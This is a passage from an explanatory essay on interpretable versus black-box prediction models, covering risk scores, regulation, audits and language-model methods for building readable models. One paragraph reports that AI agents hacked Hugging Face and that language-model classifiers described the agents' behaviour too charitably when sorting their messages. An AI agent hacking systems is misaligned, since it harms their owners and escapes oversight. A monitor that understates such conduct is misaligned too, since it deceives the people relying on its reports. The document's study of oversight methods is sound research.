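A model can be proprietary without being a black box. The US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance describes the Public Safety Assessment as proprietary in its profile of the tool, *Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, but the Utah State Courts' *Public Safety Assessment* page includes a guide to working out the scores by hand. For example, a defendant with a pending charge, a previous conviction and one missed court date last year scores 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

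APPR's *Implementing the PSA* lists four states that use the PSA statewide (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and 148 counties and cities in other states. About three-quarters of those counties and cities started in 2020 or later. equivant's *Let's Connect the Dots* claims more than 100 systems for supervision, inmate classification and risk or needs assessment, including in the corrections departments of seven states. The two figures count different things, and COMPAS is often used on people already in prison or on probation. But the PSA's spread shows that many courts will accept an interpretable score.

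Even when a risk formula is free, a company can sell software that helps courts use it. The Judicial Council of California's *Standard Amendment Coversheet* (2025) sets the prices of the software that COMPAS's maker offers the state's courts. Pretrial software costs $1,500 per user. For another $17,500 to $40,000, depending on the size of the court, the company offers a tool that uses criminal records to fill in part of an assessment such as the PSA, so clerks don't have to look up that information themselves.

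Vendors have an incentive to sell black boxes, but that incentive alone does not determine which models institutions use. A philanthropy paid to develop the PSA, but few models have such backing. Several other interpretable models outperform the PSA on the Broward County and Kentucky data.

### Who pays for a wrong prediction

If a typing error inflates a prisoner's risk score, the prisoner may spend extra years in jail, while the company that designed the score loses nothing. Rudin thinks this gives companies too little reason to make their models accurate and easy to use. She compares these companies to the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. She also cites BreezoMeter, whose air-quality model Google used during the 2018 California wildfires. The model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when other models showed dangerous pollution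 and people were finding ash on their cars. Because the model was secret, outsiders couldn't find out what had gone wrong.

These cases illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. The incentive also isn't specific to black boxes, since nobody at a foundation is jailed for errors in a free points score either. Mistakes in a short score are easier to catch, though.

The argument is weaker for a bank that builds its own credit model, because the bank loses money when a borrower it approved defaults. It has less reason to worry about refusing good borrowers, because each refusal costs it only the profit on one loan and it never finds out that the borrower would have repaid.

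### Buyers, researchers and the cost of expertise

According to Rudin, many organisations have no analysts who could build an interpretable model, and hospitals are increasingly willing to accept black boxes on trust. *Jurisdictional Resource Factors Influencing Adoption and Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* (2025) drew on interviews in seven US counties and found that staff and data affected both whether a county adopted the PSA and how it used it. APPR tells courts they will need access to local, state and national records, software to automate the scoring, and enough staff to train everyone involved. A county without these resources may well prefer to buy a complete package, whatever formula it contains.

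The evidence that buyers mistake complexity for quality is weaker. Policy Research, Inc. found that no pretrial tool significantly outperforms the others, so a court that pays more probably isn't getting better predictions. But the court might know that and want the case-management software. Many hospitals kept the first Epic sepsis model long after it had tested badly, but the model was a logistic regression, so convenience seems a better explanation than admiration for complexity.

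Researchers have their own reasons to favour black boxes. Rudin wrote in 2019 that universities trained them in deep learning but not in interpretable methods, that standard software had few tools for building interpretable models, and that many did not try because they believed such models would be less accurate. She was describing her impression of the field, not survey results, and her point about software is out of date because free packages can now fit an additive model in seconds. Researchers are still rewarded for publishing something new, but this can also lead them to invent interpretable methods, as Rudin's group has done.

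Readable models also take expert time. Someone has to decide what counts as readable in a hospital or a court, then build features that make sense to the people there. Rudin concedes that when the data are clean and complete, a black box is much easier to train. She replies that a flawed model costs more than the extra work. That is probably true for society as a whole, but the organisation that pays the analyst often doesn't suffer the harm caused by the flaw.

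### Better reasons for choosing a black box

Some institutions choose a black box because it predicts better. A large bank that profits from small gains in accuracy has a reason to choose one even if no vendor has misled it.

Another defence of black boxes is that they find subtle patterns that nobody knew about. Rudin replies that if a pattern is important enough to improve a black box's predictions, an interpretable model might find and use it too. She adds that this depends on whether the researcher can build one that is flexible enough to fit the data and still interpretable. An organisation without a researcher who can do this may get better predictions from the black box, even though an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

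Companies also argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a score, or raising it without becoming less risky. Rudin answers that a score people can game was probably badly designed. If a score measures the right things, publishing how it works should encourage people to improve them. A borrower who starts paying on time to raise her credit score also becomes a safer borrower.

This answer works when the features affect the outcome, but many features only correlate with it. Suppose people with a landline repay more often because they tend to have stable homes. An applicant who learns this can install a landline without becoming more reliable. The lender then has to drop a useful feature or keep it secret. Secrecy is easier to defend in fraud detection, where some people will try to get around any rule they can see. It makes little sense for the PSA, because defendants can't change their age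 or past convictions. Defendants can more easily lie on a questionnaire such as the one behind COMPAS, but they can often guess the better answer without seeing the formula.

### Two possible mandates

Rudin thinks only policy can overcome the profit motive, and suggests two possible rules. The first would ban deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box then could count as false advertising. Companies would have to earn money from models in another way, such as a single payment for developing one and releasing it to the public. The PSA was funded in roughly this way. She expects the rule to stop companies selling recidivism models and possibly credit scores, but warns that applying it too broadly could drive companies away from work that benefits society.

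The regulator would have to define "the same level of performance". On the credit card data in TabArena, the additive model had an AUC of 0.784 and the best boosted trees had 0.785. A rule that ignored differences below 0.005 would ban the boosted trees, and a rule that required an exact tie would allow them. The regulator would also have to decide whether an additive model with dozens of heatmaps counts as interpretable. Nobody can prove that no good interpretable model exists, so enforcement would rely on outsiders, such as universities, to prove that one does by building it. They could do this with public court records but not with a bank's private data.

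The second proposal would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then judge whether the extra accuracy is worth the loss of interpretability. This avoids setting a legal threshold, but a company that wants to sell a black box has an incentive to build a poor interpretable model for the comparison. Rudin thinks fear of criticism would make companies build it carefully. The proposal would work better if a regulator kept its own test cases and let anyone submit an interpretable model to be scored on them.

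### When an audit beats a simple model

A stricter policy than either of these would limit lenders to simple models, even if they predict worse. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compares this policy with letting lenders use any model and auditing the result.

In their theory, the lender and the regulator want different predictions. The regulator may want smaller gaps between racial groups, for example. It can't inspect the whole black box, so its audit works as follows:

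1. The regulator chooses a few variables, such as the average credit card limit.
2. It fits a linear regression that predicts the black box's scores from those variables.
3. It requires the regression's coefficients to match target values, and leaves the rest of the model alone.

The alternative is a linear model that uses only a few variables, which the regulator can control completely. Blattner and colleagues prove that the audit is better for the regulator if

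(the part of the disagreement that the audit misses) < (the part of the regulator's ideal model that the simple model misses)

where both sides are average squared errors. Suppose a simple model misses the regulator's ideal predictions by 0.020. If the lender and the regulator disagree almost entirely about one type of debt, an audit that includes this debt might miss only 0.001 of the disagreement, so the audit is better. If they disagree about hundreds of small interactions between variables, the audit might miss 0.030, and the simple model is better.

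The regulator should therefore choose variables that reveal the disagreement. Most explanation methods instead select those that best summarise the model as a whole. Blattner and colleagues tested both kinds of audit on about 300,000 credit records of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The black box was a set of boosted trees with 518 variables, while the simple model and the audits each used five. The lender approved everyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying.

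| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates, majority minus minority | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no audit | 4.5 points | 0.093 |
| Five-variable linear model | 1.8 points | 0.110 |
| Boosted trees, general audit | 0.9 points | 0.103 |
| Boosted trees, targeted audit | 0.0 points | 0.103 |

The targeted audit removed the gap in approvals, and the audited trees still predicted better than the simple model. The audit also seems harder to fool than LIME or SHAP, because it uses the model's scores for real applicants rather than for altered records.

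The results were less clear when the regulator was concerned with how the model would perform in a recession. The audited trees had a lower error than the simple model in a recession (0.156 compared with 0.196) but a higher one in normal times (0.125 compared with 0.104). Blattner and colleagues report that both the lender and the regulator would prefer the audited trees. But they assume that the lender gives normal times a weight of 80%, which makes its overall error about 0.131 with the audited trees and 0.123 with its own simple model. On these figures, the lender would prefer the simple model.

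A linear model with five variables is also a poor example of what readable models can do. An additive model could use fifty variables and fit curved relationships, and would probably have come closer to the boosted trees. The study therefore shows that a five-variable limit can make results much worse, but not how much a requirement for interpretability would worsen them. The regulator in the experiment had a great advantage because the target values came from its own ideal model, trained on the same data. A real regulator would need the data and the analysts to build such a model.

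Rudin's first proposal would have banned these boosted trees only if another readable model had matched them. A regulator could therefore combine the two policies by requiring lenders to look for an equally accurate readable model and auditing the black boxes of those who don't find one. But an audit of average gaps won't show a rejected applicant why the lender turned her down, and most of the existing law is about those reasons.

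### What the law requires now

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made entirely by a computer, if they have legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as such a decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make a contract with someone (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*). Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions.

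In 2019 Rudin noted that it was unclear whether an explanation under the GDPR had to be accurate or faithful to the model. The Court of Justice partly answered this in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian woman, CK. A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the judgment, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". The information it sent suggested that her credit was very good, even though its assessment had led to the refusal.

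The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, however complex the system. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so sending her a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. A summary by the court adds that the explanation must enable her to challenge the decision. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna had taken a different view, that she should get the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which people get the same value.

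The judgment suggests that it could be enough to tell someone how different data would have changed the result. The owner of a black box can provide this, which is called a counterfactual explanation. A surrogate model that relies on different features from the black box would probably fail the test, since it doesn't describe what was actually applied. A readable model doesn't guarantee compliance either. A five-line points score would be easy to hand over, but CK might find forty curves and a page of heatmaps no easier to understand than the formula.

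Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases (BAILII text). A company in the EU that claims secrecy can still keep its formula from the public, but it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person can see.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons in an adverse-action notice when they refuse credit.

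| Legal duty | Who benefits | What they are owed |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | a person subject to an automated decision | an explanation of the procedure and principles applied to their data |
| GDPR, Article 22 | the same person | human intervention and a chance to contest the decision |
| AI Act, Article 13 | an organisation that uses a high-risk system | enough transparency to interpret its output, and instructions that state its accuracy |
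| AI Act, Article 86 | a person who believes a decision based on such a system has harmed them | an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | a person refused credit | the specific, principal reasons |

Article 13 does not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it depends on the same definition of high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

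A US statute requires lenders to give reasons, so a regulator can't abolish that duty. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed that its lending rules stop treating a policy as discriminatory on the basis of its effects alone. This would give lenders less incentive to run the kind of audit that Blattner and colleagues recommend, but they would still have to send notices giving their reasons.

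A lender can't satisfy the American rule by telling an applicant that her score was too low. If it uses a black box, it can list the features with the worst SHAP attributions, although another method might produce a different list. Even with a points score, the main reason can depend on what the lender compares the applicant with. Suppose a lender gives up to 50 points for payment history and 30 for length of credit history, and refuses an applicant who gets 35 and 10. Compared with the maximum, she lost 15 points on payment history and 20 on length, so the main reason is her short credit history. But if the lender compares her with people who were only just approved, and they average 48 and 14, she fell short by 13 points on payment history and 4 on length, so the main reason is her payment history.

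None of these duties requires an interpretable model, or even an attempt to build one. Article 13 comes closest to Rudin's second proposal, because it requires the provider to state its system's accuracy. But a bank told that a black box has an AUC of 0.785 still won't know that an additive model could have reached 0.784.

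## Using language models to build interpretable models

A large language model can do some of the expert work behind an interpretable model, such as suggesting features and extracting them from messy records, because its training text included a great deal about medicine, crime and finance. If the language model is used only to train the interpretable model, the finished model is a set of weights or rules that runs without it. But if the language model also has to read every new case, part of each prediction still comes from a black box, because the language model is itself one.

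*Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) mentions a case where researchers chose an interpretable method over a black box. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was investigating how AI agents had hacked the company Hugging Face and had to sort the agents' messages. It could have used a language model to classify them, but such models tended to describe the agents' behaviour too charitably. METR's researchers instead had AI agents help them write simple text-matching patterns, which people could inspect.

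### A dictionary of phrases

An additive model of text has to use phrases as features, because "good" means something different after "not". But most phrases are too rare for the model to learn a reliable coefficient. In one collection of financial news, 91% of the three-word phrases in the training data occur only once. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, use a language model to share information between similar phrases. They call the results Aug-imodels. The additive version works like this:

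1. Split each training text into short phrases.
2. Feed each phrase separately through the language model, which turns it into a list of numbers. Similar phrases get similar lists.
3. Add up the lists for all the phrases in a text, and fit one weight for each position in the list.
4. Use these weights to turn each phrase's list into a single coefficient, and store it in a dictionary.

Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but suppose they had two, with weights of 1 and 2. If the list for "not good" is (0.2, −0.9), its coefficient is 0.2 × 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.6. The list for "not great" might be (0.3, −0.8), which gives a coefficient of −1.3 even if the phrase appeared only once. To classify a new film review, a program looks up its phrases and adds their coefficients. It needs the language model again only to get coefficients for phrases that aren't in the dictionary.

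The table compares this model with one that just counts phrases and with BERT, a small language model that Singh and colleagues trained further on each dataset.

| Texts | Phrase counts | Aug-imodel | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 85.0% | 92.8% | 98.0% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 75.0% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| Film reviews (SST2) | 82.8% | 86.9% | 92.4% |
| Emotions in tweets | 89.0% | 89.5% | 93.6% |

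Using the language model closed roughly half of the accuracy gap on three datasets and very little of it on the tweets. The remaining gap is four to six percentage points. The dictionary has about 147,000 three-word phrases in the Rotten Tomatoes data alone, which is too many for a reader to check every coefficient, though they can list the ones behind a single prediction.

Singh and colleagues also tried using the dictionary for the half of the texts it was most confident about and BERT for the rest. This lowered accuracy by only about half a percentage point compared with using BERT for everything. But BERT, the black box, then handles all the difficult cases, where people would most want to check the reasoning.

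The tree version starts from a phrase that CART would split on, such as "not good". A language model generates 100 similar phrases, and the program discards any that make the split worse. The tree then splits texts by whether they contain any phrase on the list. These trees predicted less well than the additive models.

### Three questions about a clinical note

A concept bottleneck model first scores concepts that people can name, then predicts from those scores alone. In early versions, experts had to choose the concepts and label every training example. A language model can now propose the concepts as yes-or-no questions and answer them for each document.

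Suppose a hospital uses a model that has a constant of −2.2 and three questions to predict which patients it will have to readmit. One invented discharge note reads: "Heart failure. Drinks a bottle of whisky most days. Blood sugar still very high despite insulin. Patient will arrange own cardiology follow-up."

| Question | Weight if yes | Language model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the note mention substance dependence? | +0.9 | yes |
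| Does the note mention uncontrolled diabetes? | +0.6 | yes |
| Has the hospital scheduled follow-up appointments? | −0.7 | no |

The total is −2.2 + 0.9 + 0.6 = −0.7, which gives a risk of 1/(1 + e^0.7), or 33%. If the language model had wrongly answered that the hospital had booked an appointment, because it misread the last sentence, the total would be −1.4 and the risk 20%. A doctor who sees the three answers can correct the wrong one and recalculate the risk.

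The hard part is choosing the questions, because there are endless possibilities. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, search for them with a method called BC-LLM, which improves the model one question at a time:

1. The language model lists key phrases in each note. A regression on part of the data, typically half, finds which phrases help predict the outcome beyond the questions the model will keep.
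2. The program drops one question, and the language model uses those phrases to propose replacements.
3. The language model answers the proposed questions for every patient.
4. The program compares the old and new questions on the rest of the data.

In the simplest version, the search always accepts a question that improves the predictions. To avoid getting stuck, it also accepts some questions that make them worse. For example, a question that makes the observed outcomes half as likely has a 50% chance of being accepted.

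Feng and colleagues used BC-LLM to add four questions about clinical notes to a hospital's model of readmission after heart failure. The existing model, which used laboratory values and other tabular data, had an AUC of 0.60. The new one reached 0.64 on 500 held-out patients, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.58 to 0.70, so the improvement could be due to chance. They compared BC-LLM with other ways of choosing questions and with word counts, but a neural network that reads the notes directly would have been a better test of how much accuracy the interpretable model loses. The final prediction also uses more than four questions because it averages several models, and the chart of their questions shows ten.

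The same method works on images. A prototype network matches patches of a photograph, whereas a concept bottleneck model uses named features such as a grey breast. Feng and colleagues split 200 bird species into 37 families and trained a model to tell the species in each family apart. BC-LLM identified 68.0% of birds correctly, compared with 66.4% for a neural network called ResNet and 65.8% for a bottleneck model built on 312 features that people had labelled. The confidence intervals overlap a lot, and the researchers retrained only ResNet's last layer on small sets of birds. BC-LLM also relied on GPT-4o-mini, itself a black box, to look at every photograph, so it would be misleading to say that a readable model beat a black box.

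### Rules and trees for tables

With tabular data, the features already have names and values, so the language model is usually not needed after training. During training, it can propose features for an ordinary algorithm to use. Kumar and colleagues describe one such method, FeatLLM, which in most of its tests wrote 200 rules for each outcome from at most 64 labelled rows. Each rule is readable, but few people would read all 400 rules for a task with two outcomes. A tabular foundation model can also be used only during training, as when Jia and colleagues used one to choose terms for an additive model.

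A language model can write a whole decision tree without any data. *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree* (2024) reports that such trees beat trees learned from data on some small datasets. Carrasco, Urrutia and Abeliuk (2025), in *Zero-Shot Decision Tree Construction via Large Language Models*, follow CART's procedure but replace its counts with the language model's estimates. To choose the first question in a tree that predicts rearrest, for example, their method would have the language model estimate how likely people with many prior arrests are to be arrested again, rather than counting them in a table. A tree built this way reflects the language model's assumptions about defendants, including any stereotypes. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) takes rules from the language model but uses a few labelled cases to arrange them into a tree.

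*Decision Tree Induction Through LLMs via Semantically-Aware Evolution* (Liu, Huynh and van der Schaar, 2025) introduces LLEGO, which combines a language model's knowledge with a search for decision trees. LLEGO starts with 25 trees that CART learned from random parts of the training data. In each round, it gives the language model four trees with their scores and prompts it to write one that scores slightly higher. If the four scores range from 0.60 to 0.70, the target is 0.71. LLEGO also prompts the model for trees that differ from the existing ones, so that the search doesn't settle on similar trees too early. It then tests all the new trees on the training data and keeps the best 25. After 25 rounds, it picks the tree that does best on separate validation data.

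On seven datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, LLEGO's trees of depth four had higher balanced accuracy than those from five other methods, including CART and the optimal-tree algorithm GOSDT. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that a tree gets right. The table shows results for five of the datasets. For the last column, the researchers hid the feature names and the task description.

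| Data | Best other method | LLEGO | LLEGO without names |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.661 | 0.663 | 0.659 |
| Credit | 0.680 | 0.684 | 0.667 |
| Diabetes | 0.704 | 0.721 | 0.701 |
| Heart disease | 0.714 | 0.751 | 0.716 |
| Liver disease | 0.660 | 0.676 | 0.651 |

Without feature names, LLEGO beat the best other method on only one of the five datasets. This comparison is slightly unfair to LLEGO because the best other method was chosen separately for each dataset after the results were known, but it suggests that most of LLEGO's advantage comes from information about what the features mean.

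The experiment also favoured methods that use prior knowledge, because Liu and colleagues trained on only 20% of each dataset, which for heart disease means 54 patients. They did this because they say all the methods perform about equally well with enough data. When the outcome was a quantity, CART did better than LLEGO on two of five datasets with trees of depth four. LLEGO took about seven minutes per dataset, and CART took a few thousandths of a second.

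Kumar and colleagues published a newer method, CLIPPER, in October 2026. It adapts SLIPPER, a rule-learning algorithm from 1999. A coding model sees up to 100 labelled rows and writes one rule as a short program, such as "more than three prior arrests and under 25". CLIPPER tests the rule on all the training rows and gives it a weight of about

½ ln(p/q)

where p and q are the shares of the total row weight that belong to positive and negative cases meeting the rule. If p is 0.30 and q is 0.10, the rule's weight is 0.55. CLIPPER then reduces the weight of the positive cases that the rule covers and raises that of the negative ones, until both add up to 0.17. The next sample therefore contains more of the cases that the rules so far get wrong. To predict, the program adds up the weights of the rules a person meets and a default that usually favours "no". It doesn't use a language model.

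The tests used public datasets, including COMPAS and home loans. The table gives the average error on seven of them for SLIPPER and for a version of CLIPPER that could check draft rules against all the training rows.

| Training rows | CLIPPER | SLIPPER |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.8% | 26.2% |
| 250 | 23.2% | 23.9% |
| 600 | 22.8% | 22.4% |
| 2,000 | 22.2% | 21.3% |

The language model helped when data were scarce, but SLIPPER, the 1999 algorithm, was better with 2,000 rows. Giving CLIPPER hints from SLIPPER's search made it better than SLIPPER at eight of the nine dataset sizes, all but 2,000 rows. Models typically had about five to fourteen rules, and a training run cost about four cents.

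CLIPPER was compared with other rule and tree learners, some of which combine many rules or trees, so the results don't show how far its performance is from that of well-tuned boosted trees. Kumar and colleagues also gave the task to general-purpose coding agents. Several agents tried to download an existing algorithm for learning readable models. Kumar and colleagues discouraged this in the experiment, but it may be the sensible choice for a lender with plenty of data.

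### Who checks the answers?

People can inspect the whole model once CLIPPER or LLEGO has built it, but only part of the readmission model. Its three weights are easy to read, but nobody can see how the language model decided that a note mentions uncontrolled diabetes. The seizure score 2HELPS2B has a similar structure, except that a neurologist answers the questions instead of a language model.

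Small error rates add up across questions. If the language model gets each of three questions right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, about 14% of notes will have at least one wrong answer. A hospital could have doctors answer the same questions for a few hundred notes and compare their answers with the language model's, ideally for different groups of patients, because the language model may misread some kinds of note more often. It would need to repeat the comparison after any update to the language model, since the interpretable model's weights were fitted to the old version's answers.

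Asking for a reason with each answer can also expose mistakes. Feng and colleagues gave their bird model a photograph of a dog wearing rainbow wings. When asked whether the image showed vibrant feathers, the language model returned a probability of 0.5, with the reason that the colours were vibrant but the wings had no feathers. A person could see from this that the answer needed checking. But the stated reason is a post hoc explanation and may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so a doctor should check the answer against the clinical note.

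### Concept scores that leak

Concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, which researchers call leakage. For example, a person would answer 0 if asked whether a blue-breasted bird has a grey breast, but a neural network might give 0.2 because blue resembles grey. Suppose a model has to use only this concept to tell apart two equally common species, one with a blue breast and one with a yellow breast. The true answer is 0 for both, so a model using the true answers could be right only half of the time. But if the network gives blue breasts 0.2 and yellow ones 0, a model using its scores can separate the species perfectly.

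*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the model's accuracy minus the best possible accuracy with the true concepts. Here the difference is 50 percentage points. Leakage also interferes with corrections. If a birdwatcher changes the 0.2 to the true answer of 0, the model will identify the wrong species.

Another way to measure leakage is to check whether a concept's score gives more information about the outcome, or about the other concepts, than the concept's true value does. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls the first task leakage and the second inter-concept leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated both for four kinds of concept model, each trained once. One kind had almost no leakage, but only because it predicts the outcome from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore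 informative only if the prediction depends on the concepts.

The simplest remedy for leakage is to restrict each concept score to yes or no. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) considers this an ad hoc fix, and it can discard useful information about uncertainty. The paper also warns that models which replace each score with a list of numbers to recover accuracy tend to leak more.

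Training the two steps separately also helps. Feng and colleagues never train the language model to predict readmission, so it doesn't learn to encode hints about readmission in its answers. They do let it give a probability when it is unsure. Even a plain yes can leak information about how ill the patient is, though. A language model that has read the whole note might answer yes to "uncontrolled diabetes" partly because the patient sounds very ill. Comparing its answers with doctors' would reveal this if its mistakes were more common among patients who were later readmitted.

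### Tables the model has already seen

Testing on held-out rows proves little if the language model was trained on those rows. *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 part of a public table and asked them to continue it word for word. GPT-4 could reproduce the well-known Iris and Wine datasets in full. Slightly changing the numbers or the format lowered the language models' accuracy at predicting outcomes by an average of six percentage points on memorised datasets, but didn't lower it on new ones.

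Memorised rows are less of a problem when a language model writes a small tree than when it predicts each outcome, because a tree of depth four can't store hundreds of rows. But the model may have memorised which cut-offs worked in published analyses of the same data. LLEGO used GPT-3.5, which could fill in missing values from a public diabetes dataset that appears to be the one in LLEGO's tests. Removing the names in that test lowered balanced accuracy from 0.721 to 0.701.

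The drop could mean that GPT-3.5 had memorized the dataset or that it was using general knowledge about diabetes. Tests on private data can help distinguish these explanations. Liu and colleagues used records of heart failure and prostate cancer that are very unlikely to have been in GPT-3.5's training data. LLEGO still beat CART on these, by 0.013 and 0.016, but it beat an ordinary evolutionary search by only 0.004 on each, which is within the variation between runs. In a similar test, Kumar and colleagues replaced all names with meaningless codes, and CLIPPER's average error at 250 rows rose from 22.7% to 23.8%.

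*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) proposes another check. It removes every row with one of the outcomes, such as all the patients with diabetes, and then asks for predictions for them. An ordinary algorithm can't predict an outcome it has never seen, so any correct predictions must come from prior knowledge. The paper attributes them to knowledge of the dataset, but a language model could presumably also use general medical knowledge to guess that someone with very high blood sugar has diabetes.

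Passing such tests doesn't prove that a dataset is new to the model. Bordt and colleagues point out that a language model may have memorised a table without reproducing it when asked, and *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) shows that earlier tests miss contamination in smaller and open models. Many researchers don't check for contamination. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) found only one paper on language models trained for tables that explicitly addressed it. The safest test for a hospital or bank is its own recent records, because they were never public.

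### Plausible questions that are wrong

A language model tends to suggest what its training text would lead people to expect, whether or not it is true of a particular hospital's patients. The strongest defence is to check its suggestions against data and reject those that fit poorly, as BC-LLM, LLEGO and CLIPPER all do. This check is missing when a language model writes a decision tree without data.

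Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, BC-LLM settles on the best questions as the amount of data grows, even if the language model's suggestions are poor. The proof doesn't establish how many patients this takes. They also tested BC-LLM on real clinical notes with simulated outcomes that depended on five known questions, about alcohol, smoking, drugs, unemployment and retirement. With 400 notes, it predicted as well as a model that started with the right questions. It did not settle on one of several similar questions about smoking, which seems reasonable because the data gave little basis for choosing between them.

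Experts' approval is weaker evidence. Four clinicians rated how predictive the readmission questions were, and BC-LLM's averaged 2.5 out of 3, compared with at most 2.1 for the other methods. A language model trained on medical writing would probably do well on this test even if its questions didn't help predict anything. The clinicians also liked that some questions suggested actions, such as making sure patients have follow-up appointments. But patients with appointments may return to the hospital less often because they have more stable lives, in which case scheduling more appointments would help less than the model's weight on that question implies.

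A language model could also check a finished additive model for implausible curves and suggest repairs. One such curve made asthma seem to protect pneumonia patients, but a language model might recognise that problem only because the case is famous. A fairer test would be to plant new faults in private data, much as Kaur and colleagues did with data scientists, then count how many faults the language model finds and how many correct curves it suggests changing.

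## Whether the argument holds for frontier AI

Rudin's argument was about models that predict one outcome from a table. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can attempt such predictions, but it can also write software and summarise case files, so how much of the argument applies depends on the task. For example, a hospital could ask a language model directly which patients will be readmitted, or it could have the model suggest questions for a readmission score that people can still read.

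Her claim that a readable model is usually about as accurate as a black box relies on features that mean something by themselves. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the effect of each token depends on the others around it. A reader would learn very little from a curve for the word "bank". But if a lender pastes an applicant's record into a prompt, the features are as meaningful as they were in the table.

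Her argument also assumes a fixed task. A rearrest score predicts one outcome, so people can test it against that outcome. Users of a frontier model set a new task with every prompt, and no developer can list all those tasks in advance.

There also has to be an outcome to measure. A borrower eventually repays or defaults, and a program passes or fails its tests, but no later event shows whether a summary of a case file was good. Even triage often lacks a clear outcome. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* graded seven language models on whether they gave 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital the same urgency level as the doctors had. The best two agreed with the doctors 61.7% of the time, but that figure doesn't show who was right when they disagreed.

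Finally, the argument requires an interpretable model that can do the task. A points score cannot write software, and Rudin told AIhub that nobody currently knows how to make large language models interpretable. Her first two steps still hold for such tasks, since people need to check serious decisions and a post hoc explanation may be unfaithful. But without an interpretable alternative, the choice is between using a model nobody can interpret and doing without one.

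Rudin's rule that anyone who wants to use a black box must show that it is needed also holds for frontier AI. A software company could easily show this for a model that writes code, but a court would find it much harder to show for a language model that predicts rearrests.

### Language models as risk scores

A language model can predict defaults or deaths without any training data from the bank or hospital, which makes it attractive to institutions that have no analysts. Some early results were poor. In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 predict which patients would leave hospital within 24 hours. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.85 for boosted trees. *ClinicalBench* (2024) tested 22 language models on clinical predictions and found they could not beat traditional methods.

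Those models are well out of date, and some other comparisons were closer. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) gave 17 language models ten facts about each person in a US census sample and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000. *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (Datta and Prahallad, 2026) tested predictions of credit card defaults. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including GPT-5, with methods trained on hospital records. *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* (Liu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) predicted which emergency patients would return within nine days and be admitted. The table gives AUCs.

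| Prediction | Language model | Logistic regression | Trained black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Credit card default | 0.72 | not reported | 0.79 |
| Death in hospital, from structured records | 0.86 | not reported | 0.94 |
| Return to emergency department, Weill Cornell | 0.746 | 0.691 | 0.723 |
| Return to emergency department, Vanderbilt | 0.789 | 0.799 | 0.720 |

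The language model beat both kinds of trained model only at Weill Cornell, where it also had the doctors' notes while the boosted trees had only the structured data. At Vanderbilt, logistic regression did best, but only 106 of the 10,000 visits sampled led to a return and admission, so the true difference could be large in either direction.

None of these comparisons tested an additive model. In TabArena, an EBM reached 0.784 on what appears to be the same credit card data. The test cases were different, but a bank that replaced the EBM with the language model in the table would probably lose both accuracy and readability.

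For predicting rearrest, the interpretable alternative to a frontier model can be very small. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) fitted a logistic regression to two variables, age and number of prior crimes, and the regression reached an AUC of 0.72 on 1,000 defendants from the COMPAS data. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) found that a language model's predictions of reoffending added nothing to the facts already recorded about defendants, even though the model had probably been trained on a good deal of research on the subject.

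### A good ranking with the wrong risks

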